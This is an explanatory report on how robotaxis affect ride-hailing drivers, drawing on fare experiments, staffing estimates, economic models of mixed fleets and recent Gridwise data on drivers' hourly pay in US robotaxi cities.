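Waymo probably has room to cut its prices. Its average winter fare, divided by the 4.25 miles of an average California ride in the third quarter of 2026, is about $4.60 a mile, more than three times the $1.35 running cost estimated earlier. This comparison is rough because Obi's trips may have been longer or shorter than 4.25 miles, and the running cost leaves out research and development. An operator with a small fleet has little reason to lower fares, since doing so mostly makes waits longer. It has more reason when cars stand idle, and the jump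 in Waymo's empty miles suggests that this may be starting to happen in California.

### How riders respond to a large price cut

The best experiment on much cheaper ride-hailing took place in Cairo. Christensen, Nino and Osman (2023), in *The Demand for Mobility*, worked with Uber to enrol 1,373 of its riders in the second half of 2019 and randomly assigned them to pay the normal fare, 25% less or 50% less for 12 weeks. Riders paying full price took an average of 1.5 Uber trips a week, compared with 3.3 for those with the 25% discount and 5.2 for those with the 50% discount.

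In the constant-elasticity formula, those responses imply an elasticity of about 2.7 for the smaller cut and 1.8 for the larger one. With these elasticities, a 6% to 9% fall in all fares would add enough rides for human drivers to keep all their trips while robotaxis carried 15% of the market. Taken at face value, the half-price result implies that human drivers would keep all their trips until robotaxis carried 71% of the market.

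Cairo's conditions favored a large response to cheaper rides, however. A bus or metro ticket cost about as much as one kilometre in an Uber, so many residents had been priced out of car travel. Only about a quarter of the participants owned a car. In American cities, most households have one, so cheaper ride-hailing competes with a car the rider has already paid for. The participants were also volunteers. About 2% of the people who received Uber's text message responded, and those who joined were younger and better off than the average resident.

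Another problem is that only the participants got the discount. Some of their extra Uber trips may have come from Careem, a rival app in the city, and a market-wide price cut would not produce that gain. A market-wide cut would also put more cars on the road, and slower traffic would discourage some of the new trips. Christensen and colleagues built a model to adjust their citywide estimates for congestion.

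Even so, much of the extra riding was new work for drivers. The half-price group travelled 49% farther across all means of transport, and the share of its trips on public transport fell by about a tenth. A trip that moves from a bus to an Uber creates as much driving work as an entirely new trip. Women responded more than men, taking 5.7 Uber trips a week at half price, against 4.8 for men. Many women switched from buses, which they considered less safe.

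Use in the half-price group also kept rising for three to five weeks before it levelled off. Estimates from brief discounts or surge pricing would therefore tend to understate how riders respond to a lasting fall in fares.

### What riders do after trying a robotaxi

Robotaxis might also attract riders without being cheaper. In *Beyond Automation*, Shen, Liang and colleagues studied a large Asian platform that added robotaxis to its app in May 2022, in one district of a major Chinese city, at about the same price as its standard service. Riders there could request a robotaxi, a human driver or both. When a rider selected both, the software sent whichever car made the network more efficient, without considering the rider's history or preferences, so chance played a large part in who got a robotaxi.

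The study compares 5,813 riders who got at least one robotaxi with 9,407 who asked for one but always got a human driver. It uses difference-in-differences, comparing how each group's ride-taking changed between the four months before the launch and the four months after. Riders who had been in a robotaxi took 23.2% more rides on the platform each week, relative to the comparison group. Most people in the sample used the app rarely, so this amounts to about one extra ride every six weeks.

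Rides from requests that left out the robotaxi option rose by 10.2%. This result matters most for drivers because it suggests that trying a robotaxi led people to use human-driven cars more as well. But it doesn't show the full change in human-driven rides, because it excludes requests that allowed either type of car. Robotaxis served some of those requests that would otherwise have gone to human drivers.

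If everyone in a city responded as these riders did, the 23.2% rise would let robotaxis take up to 19% of trips without reducing the number human drivers get. That is more than robotaxis' current share in San Francisco. But several features of the study make the figure too optimistic for a whole market.

Part of the increase came from rival platforms. Shen and colleagues identified riders who also booked through Gaode, a Chinese map app that sends one request to several ride-hailing companies. These riders took more human-driven rides on the platform inside the robotaxi district and fewer outside it, and the two changes almost exactly cancelled out. Riders who appeared to use only the platform's own app took more rides inside the district and about as many as before elsewhere. They also used the app on more days and from more places, which suggests real growth in demand.

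The estimated gain in human-driven rides also depends on the comparison group. When the researchers used similar riders who had never requested a robotaxi, the estimate fell to about a quarter of its original size and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Comparing with riders in another city gave a larger estimate than the original. Total rides rose in every version, so that result is much firmer.

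The main comparison could also overstate the effect. Someone who happened to need more rides after the launch would make more requests and so have more chances of getting a robotaxi, which means some of the extra riding could be a cause of the robotaxi trip instead of a result. To reduce this problem, the researchers matched riders who got a robotaxi with riders who asked for one in the same week but did not get it. Human-driven rides still increased, by slightly more than in the main estimate.

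The platform in the Chinese study offered robotaxis and human drivers in the same app, so riders who returned because they liked the robotaxis could also book a human driver. Waymo's app in San Francisco has no human drivers. Uber's drivers there might still gain when Waymo is busy or the destination is outside its area, but the Chinese study can't be used to estimate how often that happens. Uber expects demand for transport to keep growing but says that in many cities "drivers will face fewer, or different, trip opportunities over time".

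### Who looks after the cars

Besides driving, gig drivers clean and refuel the car, notice a soft tyre and find a passenger waiting on the wrong corner. When a robotaxi replaces the driver, someone else has to do these jobs or the company has to automate them. Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2023), in *Shifting, Not Shrinking?*, describe the operator's role as "transformed, not eliminated".

The same three researchers developed this idea in *A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions* (2026), which combined government data on occupations with archives, interviews and direct observation of taxi services. They found that automating the driving changed how work was divided across the whole service, in patterns they call distributing, consolidating and scaffolding. The labels suggest that operators may spread tasks over several jobs, gather them into one, or add jobs to support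 the automated system. Counting only lost driving hours therefore overstates the loss of work, while counting every depot job as new understates it, because drivers used to do some of that cleaning and charging unpaid between trips.

Remote assistance is the least familiar of these jobs. When a car encounters something it cannot interpret, it alerts a person, who looks at the scene and sends it information. Waymo says that its agents do not operate the controls and that the car keeps driving itself. According to KrASIA's *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*, Pony.ai's robotaxis used to stop behind a parked vehicle and wait for guidance. Now they can usually recognise the obstruction and drive around it.

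Pony.ai requires these workers to have a driving licence and a safe record, and many gig drivers could meet those requirements. Location is a bigger barrier, because remote assistants don't have to live where the cars are, and jobs in other countries don't replace the income of displaced local drivers. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, discussed the company's agents at a US Senate hearing in early 2026. *Remote drivers intervene in unusual situations* (2026), a repost of a news story, reports that some of them work in the United States but many are in other countries, such as the Philippines.

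Cleaning, charging, repairs and roadside response have to be done near the cars. Waymo's California cars average about 170 miles a day, which takes about 60 kilowatt-hours on the earlier assumptions. That is most of the battery capacity of many electric cars, so each Waymo needs charging about once a day. Unless a machine plugs the car in, a worker has to, and can clean it at the same time. Roadside crews go out when a car has a flat tyre, a crash or a problem that remote staff cannot solve.

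Operators rarely publish what they or their contractors pay for this work. The driver in the earlier example keeps $16.50 an hour after vehicle costs, so a depot job with a higher wage would raise the driver's hourly earnings. The driver would also gain an employee's legal protections but could no longer choose when to work.

### Support jobs per 100 robotaxis

The number of staff per car affects fares as well as jobs, because a robotaxi that needed a full-time attendant would save little money. In *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services*, Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston (2024) itemized the costs of a traditional taxi and a robotaxi service to see when robotaxis could compete.

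California's data give a rough idea of the remote work involved. Waymo's remote assistance stops in the third quarter come to a little under one per car per day, or about 3.5 an hour for every 100 cars. If each took five minutes, one person could handle 100 cars and be busy less than a third of the time. But requests bunch together, especially when a storm or blackout stops many cars at once, so an operator needs spare staff. The following estimate gives a low and a high case for 100 cars:

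- One to three remote assistants are on duty at all hours.
- One or two roadside workers are on duty at all hours.
- Cleaning and charging take 20 to 40 minutes of staff time per car per day.
- Repairs and inspections take one to two hours per car per week.
- Staff spend 80 to 160 hours a week helping riders by phone or chat.

| Work for 100 robotaxis | Staff hours per week, low case | High case |
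|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | 168 | 504 |
| Roadside response | 168 | 336 |
| Cleaning and charging | 233 | 467 |
| Repairs and inspections | 100 | 200 |
| Rider support | 80 | 160 |
| Total | 749 | 1,667 |
| Full-time jobs at 40 hours | 19 | 42 |

These are illustrative assumptions, not company figures, and they leave out engineers and head-office staff, whose work serves many cities at once. The high case is probably near the upper limit. At $30 an hour including benefits and payroll taxes, depot and repair staff alone would cost about $10,400 per car each year, out of the $11,000 that the earlier estimate allowed for repairs, cleaning and depot space.

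By the estimate in the previous section, 100 robotaxis carry trips that would take human drivers 8,500 online hours a week, or about 212 full-time jobs. Support work would add back 9% to 20% of those hours, or roughly three to six minutes of staff time per ride, compared with 30 minutes of a driver's online time. The 100 cars do the work of about 425 people driving 20 hours a week, so there would be one full-time support job for every 10 to 23 of those drivers. Remote assistance and rider support make up a third or more of the support work and could move abroad, which would leave 13 to 25 full-time jobs in the city.

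New rides change this balance more than staffing does. If half of the robotaxi rides were trips that no gig driver would have served, 100 cars would displace about 106 full-time jobs and create 19 to 42. Total paid hours would stay level only if 80% to 91% of the rides were new. Human-driven trips could also increase, as the Chinese study found on one platform, but the share of new rides and the size of any such increase are unknown in California.

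The staffing ratios are consistent with Uber's view that support roles will not employ most displaced drivers. At these ratios, the 20,000 cars that Waymo plans to have by the end of 2027 would need 3,700 to 8,300 support workers but would do driving work equivalent to 42,500 full-time jobs.

The ratio of remote staff to cars is likely to fall as the technology improves. KrASIA reports that Pony.ai's cars need help in fewer situations than they did four years ago, which leaves remote staff more time for unusual cases and for passengers. That may make the job more varied, but it also lets each person look after more cars. Remote work doesn't necessarily shrink when rides do, though. In California, Waymo's stops held steady at 4.9 per 1,000 miles between the second and third quarters, even as rides fell, because the cars were driving more miles empty.

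## What models of mixed fleets predict for drivers' pay and numbers

When robotaxis take more trips than they add, human drivers have less fare money to share. Their hourly earnings fall, their hours of work fall, or both, depending on how readily people start and stop driving when pay changes. In fuller models, a platform also chooses its robotaxi fleet, its wages and who gets each trip. Most of these models predict losses for drivers, but a few identify conditions in which pay and driver numbers both rise.

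### Sharing a smaller pot of money

The following model is an illustration and comes from no published study. Drivers in a city share a pot of revenue, *R*, which is what riders pay for human-driven trips less the platform's fee. If drivers work *H* hours in total, average hourly earnings before car costs are:

*w = R ÷ H*

People offer more hours when pay is higher. The labour supply elasticity, *ε*, is the percentage change in hours when hourly earnings change by 1%. Holding it constant gives:

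*H = k × w^ε*

Here *k* stands for the size of the local pool of potential drivers. Combining the two equations gives hourly earnings:

*w = (R ÷ k)^(1/(1 + ε))*

With an elasticity of 2, the exponent is one-third. A 20% fall in revenue then cuts hourly earnings to 0.8^(1/3), or 93% of their old level, and hours to 0.93 squared, or 86%. With an elasticity of 0.5, earnings fall to 86% and hours to 93%.

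| Labour supply elasticity | Change in hourly earnings | Change in hours worked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20% | none |
| 0.5 | −14% | −7% |
| 1 | −11% | −11% |
| 2 | −7% | −14% |
| 5 | −4% | −17% |

Car costs make net pay fall by a larger percentage than gross pay. For the driver in the earlier example, a 20% loss of revenue at an elasticity of 2 cuts gross pay by about 7%, from $22.50 to about $20.90 an hour, and net pay by nearly 10%, from $16.50 to $14.90.

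Economists measure what workers gain from a job by their surplus, the amount they earn above the least they would have accepted. In this model drivers' surplus equals *R ÷ (1 + ε)*, so a 20% fall in revenue cuts it by 20% whatever the elasticity. If drivers share $1 million a week, they lose about $67,000 of surplus at an elasticity of 2 and $133,000 at 0.5. The rest of the lost $200,000 was payment for time that drivers can now use in other ways. Drivers with good alternatives therefore lose much less than the drop in revenue suggests.

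### How readily drivers come and go

The most useful evidence on the elasticity of driver supply comes from changes in Uber's fares. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023), in *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*, found that after Uber raised fares, drivers earned more per trip and, at first, more per hour. Drivers then worked longer hours, while the higher fares put off some riders, so drivers spent a smaller share of their time carrying passengers. Within about two months, hourly earnings were back near their old level. An earlier version, *Labor Market Equilibration Evidence from Uber*, describes the supply of drivers as "highly elastic" and suggests this is because drivers can work as many hours as they like and new drivers face few barriers.

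This result doesn't give *ε* directly, because the fare changes also altered the number of riders. But a small elasticity would have left hourly earnings clearly higher, so the evidence suggests that *ε* is well above 1 over periods of two months or more.

Modellers have assumed a wide range of values for the elasticity of driver supply, none of them measured. Yang (2023), in *Essays on On-Demand Transportation Services*, assumes that the number of drivers rises in proportion to expected pay, an elasticity of 1. Lian and van Ryzin (2025), in *Capturing the Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles in Ride Hailing*, assume that the hourly pay needed to attract another driver rises by 20 cents for every 1,000 drivers in one simulation and by 80 cents in another. If the first driver would work for $15 an hour, these figures imply elasticities of about 6.7 and 2.5 at the driver numbers in their simulations.

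An elasticity of 2 is a cautious assumption for American drivers over several months. An elasticity of 0.5 is more plausible for the first few weeks, or where driving is a last resort. Many Chinese drivers who took up the work after losing a job would probably keep driving at lower pay. Drivers with a car loan may also leave more slowly when pay falls than new drivers join when it rises, and studies of fare increases can't detect that.

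When drivers can join and leave freely, losing trips to robotaxis leads some to log off and fewer to sign up, which limits the fall in hourly pay for those who remain. Suppose drivers in a city complete 100,000 app trips a day in 50,000 online hours, and robotaxis take 20,000 of those trips. If every driver kept the same hours, each would complete 1.6 trips an hour instead of two and earn $18 an hour before costs. If the elasticity of hours with respect to hourly pay is 2, hours instead settle at about 43,100 a day, and drivers complete 1.86 trips an hour and earn $20.90. Data on hourly pay would show a 7% fall but not the loss of 6,900 hours of work a day, equal to about 2,400 people driving 20 hours a week.

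### When the platform buys the robotaxis

In this simple model, robotaxis arrive from outside and the platform does not respond. In practice, a platform that adds robotaxis to its network makes further decisions that affect drivers. *To Own or Not to Own?* (2026), which reviews research on mixed fleets, describes a common approach in which the platform commits to robotaxi capacity in advance, while human drivers turn up only when the pay makes it worthwhile.

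Raising drivers' wages in a mixed fleet can lead to fewer people driving. Castro and Frazelle (2024) show this in *Getting Out of Your Own Way*, which models a platform that sets both the drivers' wage and the size of its own robotaxi fleet. A higher wage makes human-driven trips more expensive for the platform, so it buys more robotaxis. These take trips that people would have driven, and some drivers stay away because they expect longer waits.

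The driver in the earlier example earns $37.50 for each hour with a passenger aboard, or $22.50 an hour online at 60% utilisation. If the platform raised the rate by 10%, to $41.25, but bought enough robotaxis to cut utilisation to 50%, the driver's earnings would fall to about $20.60 an hour online.

Castro and Frazelle also consider a platform that can buy more robotaxis after seeing how many drivers turn up. This flexibility can start what they call a "race to the top", in which wages and robotaxi purchases push each other higher. In some cases, the platform's profit falls by more than 38%, and it still recruits few drivers. A likely reason is that drivers who expect a larger fleet need a higher wage to join, and the higher wage gives the platform more reason to enlarge the fleet. A platform that could credibly promise to limit its fleet would avoid this problem.

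Uber similarly argues that robotaxi operators may start in cities where local rules tie drivers' benefits to fares, because replacing a driver saves more money there. Uber would benefit from weaker benefit rules, but its argument is consistent with the model.

Siddiq and Taylor's *Ride-hailing Platforms* models competition between two platforms, only one of which can buy robotaxis. That platform chooses its fleet, then both set fares and wages, and riders and drivers respond. If the fleet is small, the platform uses every robotaxi and hires drivers only for the trips its fleet can't cover. With a larger fleet it hires no drivers, and with a still larger one it leaves some robotaxis parked.

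The platform hires no drivers when robotaxis are cheap and the two companies compete hard for the same drivers. Competition for drivers normally raises their pay, but in this model it also makes replacing them more attractive. Stronger competition for drivers leads the platform to buy more robotaxis if the companies don't also compete for riders, but fewer if they do and some further conditions hold.

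The published version of *Ride-Hailing Platforms* compares robotaxis owned by platforms with robotaxis owned by individuals. Under both arrangements, expensive robotaxis leave drivers and riders worse off as a group. Total welfare, which also includes the platforms' profits, always rises with individually owned robotaxis but falls with platform-owned ones when they are expensive. The combined result for drivers and riders doesn't show whether one group gains at the other's expense. Cheap robotaxis, for example, could cut fares enough for riders' gains to outweigh heavy losses among drivers.

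### Who gets the trip first

Dispatch priority is the rule that decides whether a robotaxi or a human driver gets the first offer of a trip. It matters when a city's cars can carry more trips than riders request. Suppose 400 drivers can carry 800 trips an hour, a robotaxi fleet can carry 600, and riders request 1,000.

| Dispatch rule | Trips that people drive | Trips per driver per hour | Hourly earnings before costs |
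|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers first | 800 | 2.0 | $22.50 |
| No priority | 571 | 1.4 | $16.10 |
| Robotaxis first | 400 | 1.0 | $11.25 |

If riders requested 1,400 trips or more, every car would be busy and the rule would make no difference. The rule therefore affects drivers most in quiet hours and in cities that already have too many drivers.

A platform that owns its robotaxis has a strong reason to send them first. At a 25% fee rate, it keeps $3.75 of a $15 fare when a human drives. If one of its idle robotaxis takes the ride, it keeps the full $15 minus about 70 cents for electricity and remote help, based on the earlier estimates. Most of the robotaxi's other costs are the same whether it carries the rider or stands still. The incentive is less clear when another company owns the car, as Waymo does when it takes Uber bookings in Phoenix. The platform must then pay the owner a share of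 the fare, so the better choice depends on their contract.

*On the Societal Impact of Human-Technology Interaction* (Gao, 2024) studies firms that combine supply they pay for whether or not it is busy, such as a robotaxi fleet, with contractors who come and go. A firm does better using only one kind of supply unless it gives one of them priority. Giving its own supply priority makes that supply more productive but drives some contractors away. The firm therefore tends to prioritise its own supply when the market has too many workers. It may prioritise contractors when workers are scarce, because a few more of them then make a large difference. A related chapter models New York, where adding robotaxis could drive enough drivers out of the market to worsen service, especially in outlying areas.

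*Ride-Sharing Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (2019) assumes the opposite rule, that the platform sends a robotaxi only when no human drivers are left at a location, on the grounds that a platform would want to keep drivers engaged. Even with this rule, a mixed fleet is the most profitable option over a range of robotaxi costs.

Sending robotaxis before human drivers is a good rule for the platform, but not always the best one. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on Ride-Hailing Platforms with Strategic Human Drivers*, model a city with any number of districts. In one of their examples, the platform earns more by leaving convenient trips to human drivers and sending robotaxis to districts that drivers would have to reach without a passenger. They prove that in a city with two districts, sending robotaxis first costs the platform at most 20% of its maximum profit,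 and their numerical tests suggest the same limit for cities with more districts.

Neither plan protects drivers from idle time. Gao and colleagues prove that under the most profitable plan, the whole robotaxi fleet is busy whenever any driver has work, so only human drivers spend time queuing for riders. The platform can also gain by hiding some requests from drivers and leaving those riders without a car, because drivers who see fewer requests in one district are more likely to move to another.

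### How robotaxis could raise drivers' pay

The most optimistic result for drivers also depends on the platform's ability to influence where they go. Benjaafar, Wang and Yang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Workers When Workers Are Strategic*, find that adding robotaxis has two opposing effects. The platform replaces the drivers who would be most expensive to attract (the displacement effect), but it also uses robotaxis to steer the remaining drivers towards places with more riders (the incentive effect). When the incentive effect is stronger, the platform hires more drivers and pays them more.

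Yang gives an earlier version of the model in full. It has two locations with unequal demand, such as a city centre and a suburb. Suppose that each hour 200 riders want to go from the centre to the suburb, only 20 want to go the other way, and every trip takes an hour. After a drop-off in the suburb, a driver can go back empty or queue for one of the 20 return trips. A driver who goes back empty is paid for one hour in every two. A driver who queues is paid for both hours of the round trip but not for the wait, so queuing pays better if the wait is under two hours. Drivers therefore start going back empty only when 40 others are already queuing.

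This is costly for the platform, because to serve the other 180 riders in the centre it has to attract enough drivers that 40 of them sit idle in the suburb. If the pool of potential drivers is fairly small, extra drivers are expensive and the platform does not serve those riders. It then hires at most 40 drivers, who carry 20 riders an hour each way.

Robotaxis with dispatch priority can remove the queue of drivers in the suburb. Forty robotaxis can carry 20 riders an hour in each direction, which covers every trip that starts in the suburb. Drivers then have no reason to wait there and go straight back to the centre, where there are plenty of riders. Each driver spends only half the time on paid trips but serves riders whom the platform used to turn away, so the platform can afford to hire more drivers.

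Solving Yang's equations for these numbers shows how much the outcome depends on the size of the driver pool. The table is for a robotaxi that costs 60% of what riders pay for a fully occupied hour.

| People who might drive | Drivers hired without robotaxis | Drivers hired with robotaxis | Pay per hour online, as a share of the fare for an hour's ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 30 | falls from 40% to 30% |
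| 400 | 40 | 100 | rises from 10% to 25% |
| 2,000 | 440 | 360 | falls from 22% to 18% |

Drivers gain only when the driver pool is medium-sized and robotaxis are moderately priced. When the pool is small, attracting drivers is expensive and robotaxis mainly replace them. When it is very large, the platform hires enough people to serve every rider even without robotaxis, so it does not need the incentive effect. If robotaxis are very cheap, the platform buys enough to replace most drivers, and if they are very expensive, it buys too few to change where drivers go.

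Yang also proves that drivers never gain if the platform offers trips to human drivers first or picks between cars at random. Putting drivers first leaves the queue in the suburb as attractive as before, and under random choice the robotaxis join the queue without making it less attractive. Drivers can therefore gain here only if the platform offers trips to robotaxis first, the rule that took the most trips from drivers in the previous example.

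The result depends on the strong assumptions that a single platform owns the robotaxis, faces no rival and decides where each one goes. The model also holds fares fixed, so robotaxis don't attract riders by being cheaper. San Francisco doesn't fit the model, because Waymo has no reason to place its cars where they would make Uber's drivers more productive. A hybrid network comes closer, but only if the platform can direct its partners' cars.

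### Shared and separate apps

Lian and van Ryzin examine this difference between hybrid and robotaxi-only networks. In their model, a fixed fleet of robotaxis and a flexible pool of drivers serve a city where demand varies. They compare four markets, in which the robotaxis either share an app with human drivers or use a separate one, and belong either to one company or to many competing suppliers.

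Sharing an app helps because a busy network wastes less time. When more cars are free, the nearest one is closer to the rider. The online appendix by Lian and van Ryzin expresses this as:

*vehicles needed = a × trips^(1/(1 + r)) + trip time × trips*

The first term covers cars that are waiting or on their way to a pickup, and the second covers cars with a rider aboard. With *r* at 0.4, the value used in the simulations, the first term rises by only 64% when trips per hour double. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026) uses a natural experiment on Lyft drivers, and its preliminary estimates support the idea of increasing returns to scale. When drivers became more active, riders also opened the app more often.

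The formula gives an estimate of what drivers lose when robotaxis run on a separate app. Suppose a drivers' app with 60% utilisation lost 15% of its trips, a robotaxi share like San Francisco's, and the number of drivers fell to the most efficient level. The thinner network would lower utilisation to about 59% and hourly earnings by about 2%. If the app lost half its trips, utilisation would fall to 55% and hourly earnings by 8%. Drivers on a shared app would avoid these cuts in hourly earnings, but they would still lose trips to robotaxis.

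Lian and van Ryzin prove that when robotaxis and human drivers work through separate apps, the entry of robotaxis always makes drivers as a group worse off if the supply of drivers is not perfectly elastic. The extra supply of rides lowers fares, so some people stop driving. With fewer drivers, pickups take longer and the remaining drivers spend less of their time carrying passengers, which leads more of them to leave.

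Drivers who share an app with robotaxis can gain if the number of drivers responds weakly enough to changes in pay. In one small market with 500 requests an hour, for example, human drivers can't cover their costs on their own. With five robotaxis, the network is busy enough for some people to earn a living from it, and with ten, more people can. Small robotaxi fleets also helped drivers in an example with 50,000 requests an hour. But the researchers chose these fleet sizes, and a company maximizing profit might buy many more cars.

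They also simulated what happens when robotaxi owners choose the fleet, using New York's ride-hailing demand from June 2019 and a robotaxi that costs $180,000 over three years. The columns below use the two supply curves described earlier, with elasticities of roughly 6.7 and 2.5.

| Market | Average number of drivers working, more elastic supply | Less elastic supply |
|---|---|---|
| No robotaxis | 13,231 | 12,487 |
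| Shared app, one robotaxi supplier | 2,715 | 3,991 |
| Shared app, competing suppliers | 1,500 | 1,157 |
| Separate apps, one supplier | 553 | 511 |
| Separate apps, competing suppliers | 1,194 | 897 |

In the simulation, the number of drivers falls by at least two-thirds in every market, and drivers' surplus falls by 85% to 99%. The simulation describes a mature industry in which robotaxis can make any trip, so it is a poor guide to the next year or two. But it shows that the gains possible with a few robotaxis can disappear once owners are free to expand.

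Drivers are hurt least when a single supplier offers its robotaxis on a shared app, partly because a supplier without competitors buys fewer robotaxis. They are hurt most when a single supplier uses a separate app, which is close to the situation in San Francisco while Waymo dominates. If the supply of drivers is elastic enough, that arrangement also makes fares higher than they were without robotaxis, even though robotaxis cost less to run. Fares are always lower with competing suppliers than with a single one.

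Drivers keep some work in this model because demand rises and falls. A robotaxi has a fixed cost for every hour of its life, whether or not it is working. In each hour that it does work, it saves the difference between a driver's minimum pay and its own running cost. With one supplier, a shared app and perfectly elastic labour, buying another robotaxi is worthwhile if:

*share of hours in which riders need it ≥ fixed cost per hour ÷ (driver's minimum pay − robotaxi's running cost)*

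If the fixed cost is $8 an hour, the running cost is $6 and drivers need at least $20, robotaxis serve any level of demand reached at least 57% of the time, and human drivers cover the rarer peaks. If the fixed cost halves to $4, the threshold drops to 29% and drivers lose much of the remaining peak work. Uber's argument that hybrid networks will use people for busy periods is therefore sound while robotaxis are expensive, but weakens as they get cheaper.

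Noh, Tunca and Xu, in *Evolution of Ride Services*, are more optimistic that human-driven services will survive. They model competition between a ride-hailing platform and a company that owns and operates its robotaxis. In many of the larger markets they consider, the platform ends up with more riders, higher profits and shorter waits, even if its costs are higher. Maryland Smith Research's *Why Uber's Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026) gives one reason. A platform can attract more drivers by lowering its fee rate, while a robotaxi company has to buy cars and risks large losses if it can't fill them.

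Platforms could also protect drivers in a price war by lowering their fee rates. If fares fell by 10%, a platform that charges 25% could keep drivers' pay per trip unchanged by cutting its rate to about 17%. DiDi would have to cut its rate from the 2024 average of 14% to about 4%. Platforms have no obligation to do this, and a platform can survive while paying its drivers less. Noh and colleagues also find that the arrival of a robotaxi company can reduce the total number of vehicles on the road, because more human-driven cars leave than robotaxis arrive.

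### When drivers gain and when they lose

In these models, drivers gain mostly when robotaxis and human drivers share a single app, when the robotaxi fleet is limited, or both. Drivers lose under a wider range of conditions.

| Condition | Effect on drivers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers' total revenue falls and people join and leave freely | Hours fall more than hourly earnings | Revenue-sharing model; Hall and colleagues |
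| Drivers' total revenue falls and drivers have few alternatives | Hourly earnings fall more than hours | Revenue-sharing model |
| The platform responds to higher wages by buying robotaxis | A higher wage can mean fewer drivers | Castro and Frazelle |
| Robotaxis are cheap and platforms compete hard for drivers | The platform with robotaxis may hire nobody | Siddiq and Taylor |
| Robotaxis get trips first and there are more cars than riders | Drivers wait longer and earn less per hour | Dispatch example above; Gao and colleagues |
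| Robotaxis use a separate app | Fewer people drive, and drivers' surplus falls | Lian and van Ryzin |
| Owners choose the fleet size in a large city | Driver numbers fall by two-thirds or more, even on a shared app | Lian and van Ryzin |
| Robotaxis get trips first, demand is lopsided, and the driver pool and robotaxi cost are moderate | Pay and driver numbers can both rise | Benjaafar and colleagues |
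| Robotaxis share an app with drivers, the fleet is small and driver supply is inelastic | Pay and driver numbers can both rise | Lian and van Ryzin |
| The platform cuts its fee rate to compete with a robotaxi company | Drivers' pay per trip can hold steady while fares fall | Fee example above; Maryland Smith Research |

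## What has happened to drivers' earnings so far

In 2025, hourly pay for human drivers fell in most US cities with robotaxis but rose slightly across the country. By mid-2026, drivers in San Francisco were earning more per quarter than two years earlier, while drivers in Los Angeles were earning less overall. Nearly all the American evidence comes from one data company, Gridwise, and from a few sentences published by Uber. The only formal estimate of robotaxis' effect on earnings is for taxi drivers in Wuhan.

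### Hourly pay to July 2025

Gridwise, which collects data from drivers and sells analyses of it, has compared robotaxi cities with the rest of the country three times, using different periods and measures.

The earliest comparison, The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*, covers July 2024 to July 2025. It shows that hourly pay fell in all four robotaxi cities studied, by between 3.8% in Phoenix and 6.9% in San Francisco, while it rose 1.0% nationwide. Consumer prices rose 2.7% over the same year, so hourly pay nationwide also fell slightly after inflation.

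The same report gives changes in utilisation, which help show where the losses came from. Hourly pay equals utilisation multiplied by pay per hour with a passenger aboard, so dividing the change in hourly pay by the change in utilisation gives the change in pay per hour with a passenger, shown in the last column below.

| Place | Hourly pay | Utilisation | Implied pay per hour with a passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
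| Los Angeles | −4.7% | −8.6% | +4.3% |
| San Francisco | −6.9% | −3.1% | −3.9% |
| Austin | −5.3% | +1.3% | −6.5% |
| Phoenix | −3.8% | +1.4% | −5.1% |
| Nationwide | +1.0% | −2.9% | +4.0% |

Los Angeles drivers earned less because they spent more time waiting. Waymo could have caused this by taking riders, but so could an increase in the number of human drivers. In Austin and Phoenix, drivers were slightly busier than a year earlier but earned less for each occupied hour, which a loss of riders does not directly explain. Robotaxis may have absorbed some of the busy-hour requests that push up fares, or the platforms may have cut pay for other reasons. Smaller incentive payments don't account for Austin's result, because incentives per trip fell less there (about 33%) than nationwide (47.1%).

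Austin also had too few robotaxis to explain a fall of 5.3%. The Rideshare Guy puts the fleet at 100 Waymos. If each gave 170 rides a week, the California average in 2026, together they would have given 17,000. Austin's metropolitan area has about 0.7% of the US population, so at the national rate its residents would take roughly 500,000 ride-hailing trips a week. Robotaxis would have had a little over 3% of the market. Even if every robotaxi ride had replaced one with a human driver, and no driver had worked fewer hours, hourly pay would have fallen by only about 3%.

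Some Austin drivers told The Rideshare Guy that their earnings had dropped by 30% to 40% since Waymo arrived. Drivers who worked mainly in Waymo's service area could have lost much more than the city average. Those interviewed may also have been comparing weekly pay, which falls faster than hourly pay when fewer hours are worth working. But drivers who agree to an interview on this subject are probably not typical.

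### Trips per hour in late 2025

Gridwise (2026) added Atlanta to the comparison and looked at the last quarter of 2025. Drivers in the five robotaxi cities completed 5.3% fewer trips per hour than a year earlier, compared with a 2.6% decline nationally. For a driver who used to complete two trips an hour, that gap amounts to about one fewer trip every 18 hours online. Trips per hour fell faster than the national average in four of the five cities, and by almost 10% in Los Angeles.

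Hourly pay fell less than trips did. The Rideshare Guy's *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Bite Into Human Rideshare* gives declines of 3.7% in Los Angeles, 1.7% in San Francisco and 0.4% in Phoenix, compared with a national rise of 1.8%. These figures are before car costs and exclude tips. Gross hourly pay did not fall in Austin or Atlanta.

In Los Angeles, trips per hour fell by 10% and hourly pay fell by 3.7%, which implies that pay per trip rose by about 7%. Trips may have become longer. According to Quartz, utilisation (the share of drivers' time spent with passengers) fell by 2.5% in the five cities, compared with 2.1% nationwide. If drivers in those cities also completed 5.3% fewer trips, the average trip took about 3% longer. The same calculation for the whole country gives an increase of about 0.5%.

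Robotaxis may have taken short trips inside their service areas and left longer ones to human drivers. That would fit Waymo's limits on freeway driving at the time, but slower traffic would also make trips longer. Quartz notes that the data don't show whether higher pay per trip came from higher fares, platforms paying drivers more generously or a different mix of rides.

Quartz also reports that hourly base pay, which leaves out bonuses and incentives, fell in Austin, Los Angeles and San Francisco. Since Austin's gross hourly pay did not fall, extra payments probably made up the difference there.

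### Fee rates and bonuses to mid-2026

The most recent comparison, Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, focuses on the platforms' share of the fare. It reports that from the second quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2026, the median fee rate fell by 17.6% in the five robotaxi cities and rose by 6.9% in the rest of the country. The median fee per trip fell from $2.61 to $2.25 in the robotaxi cities and rose by 19.2% to $3.54 elsewhere.

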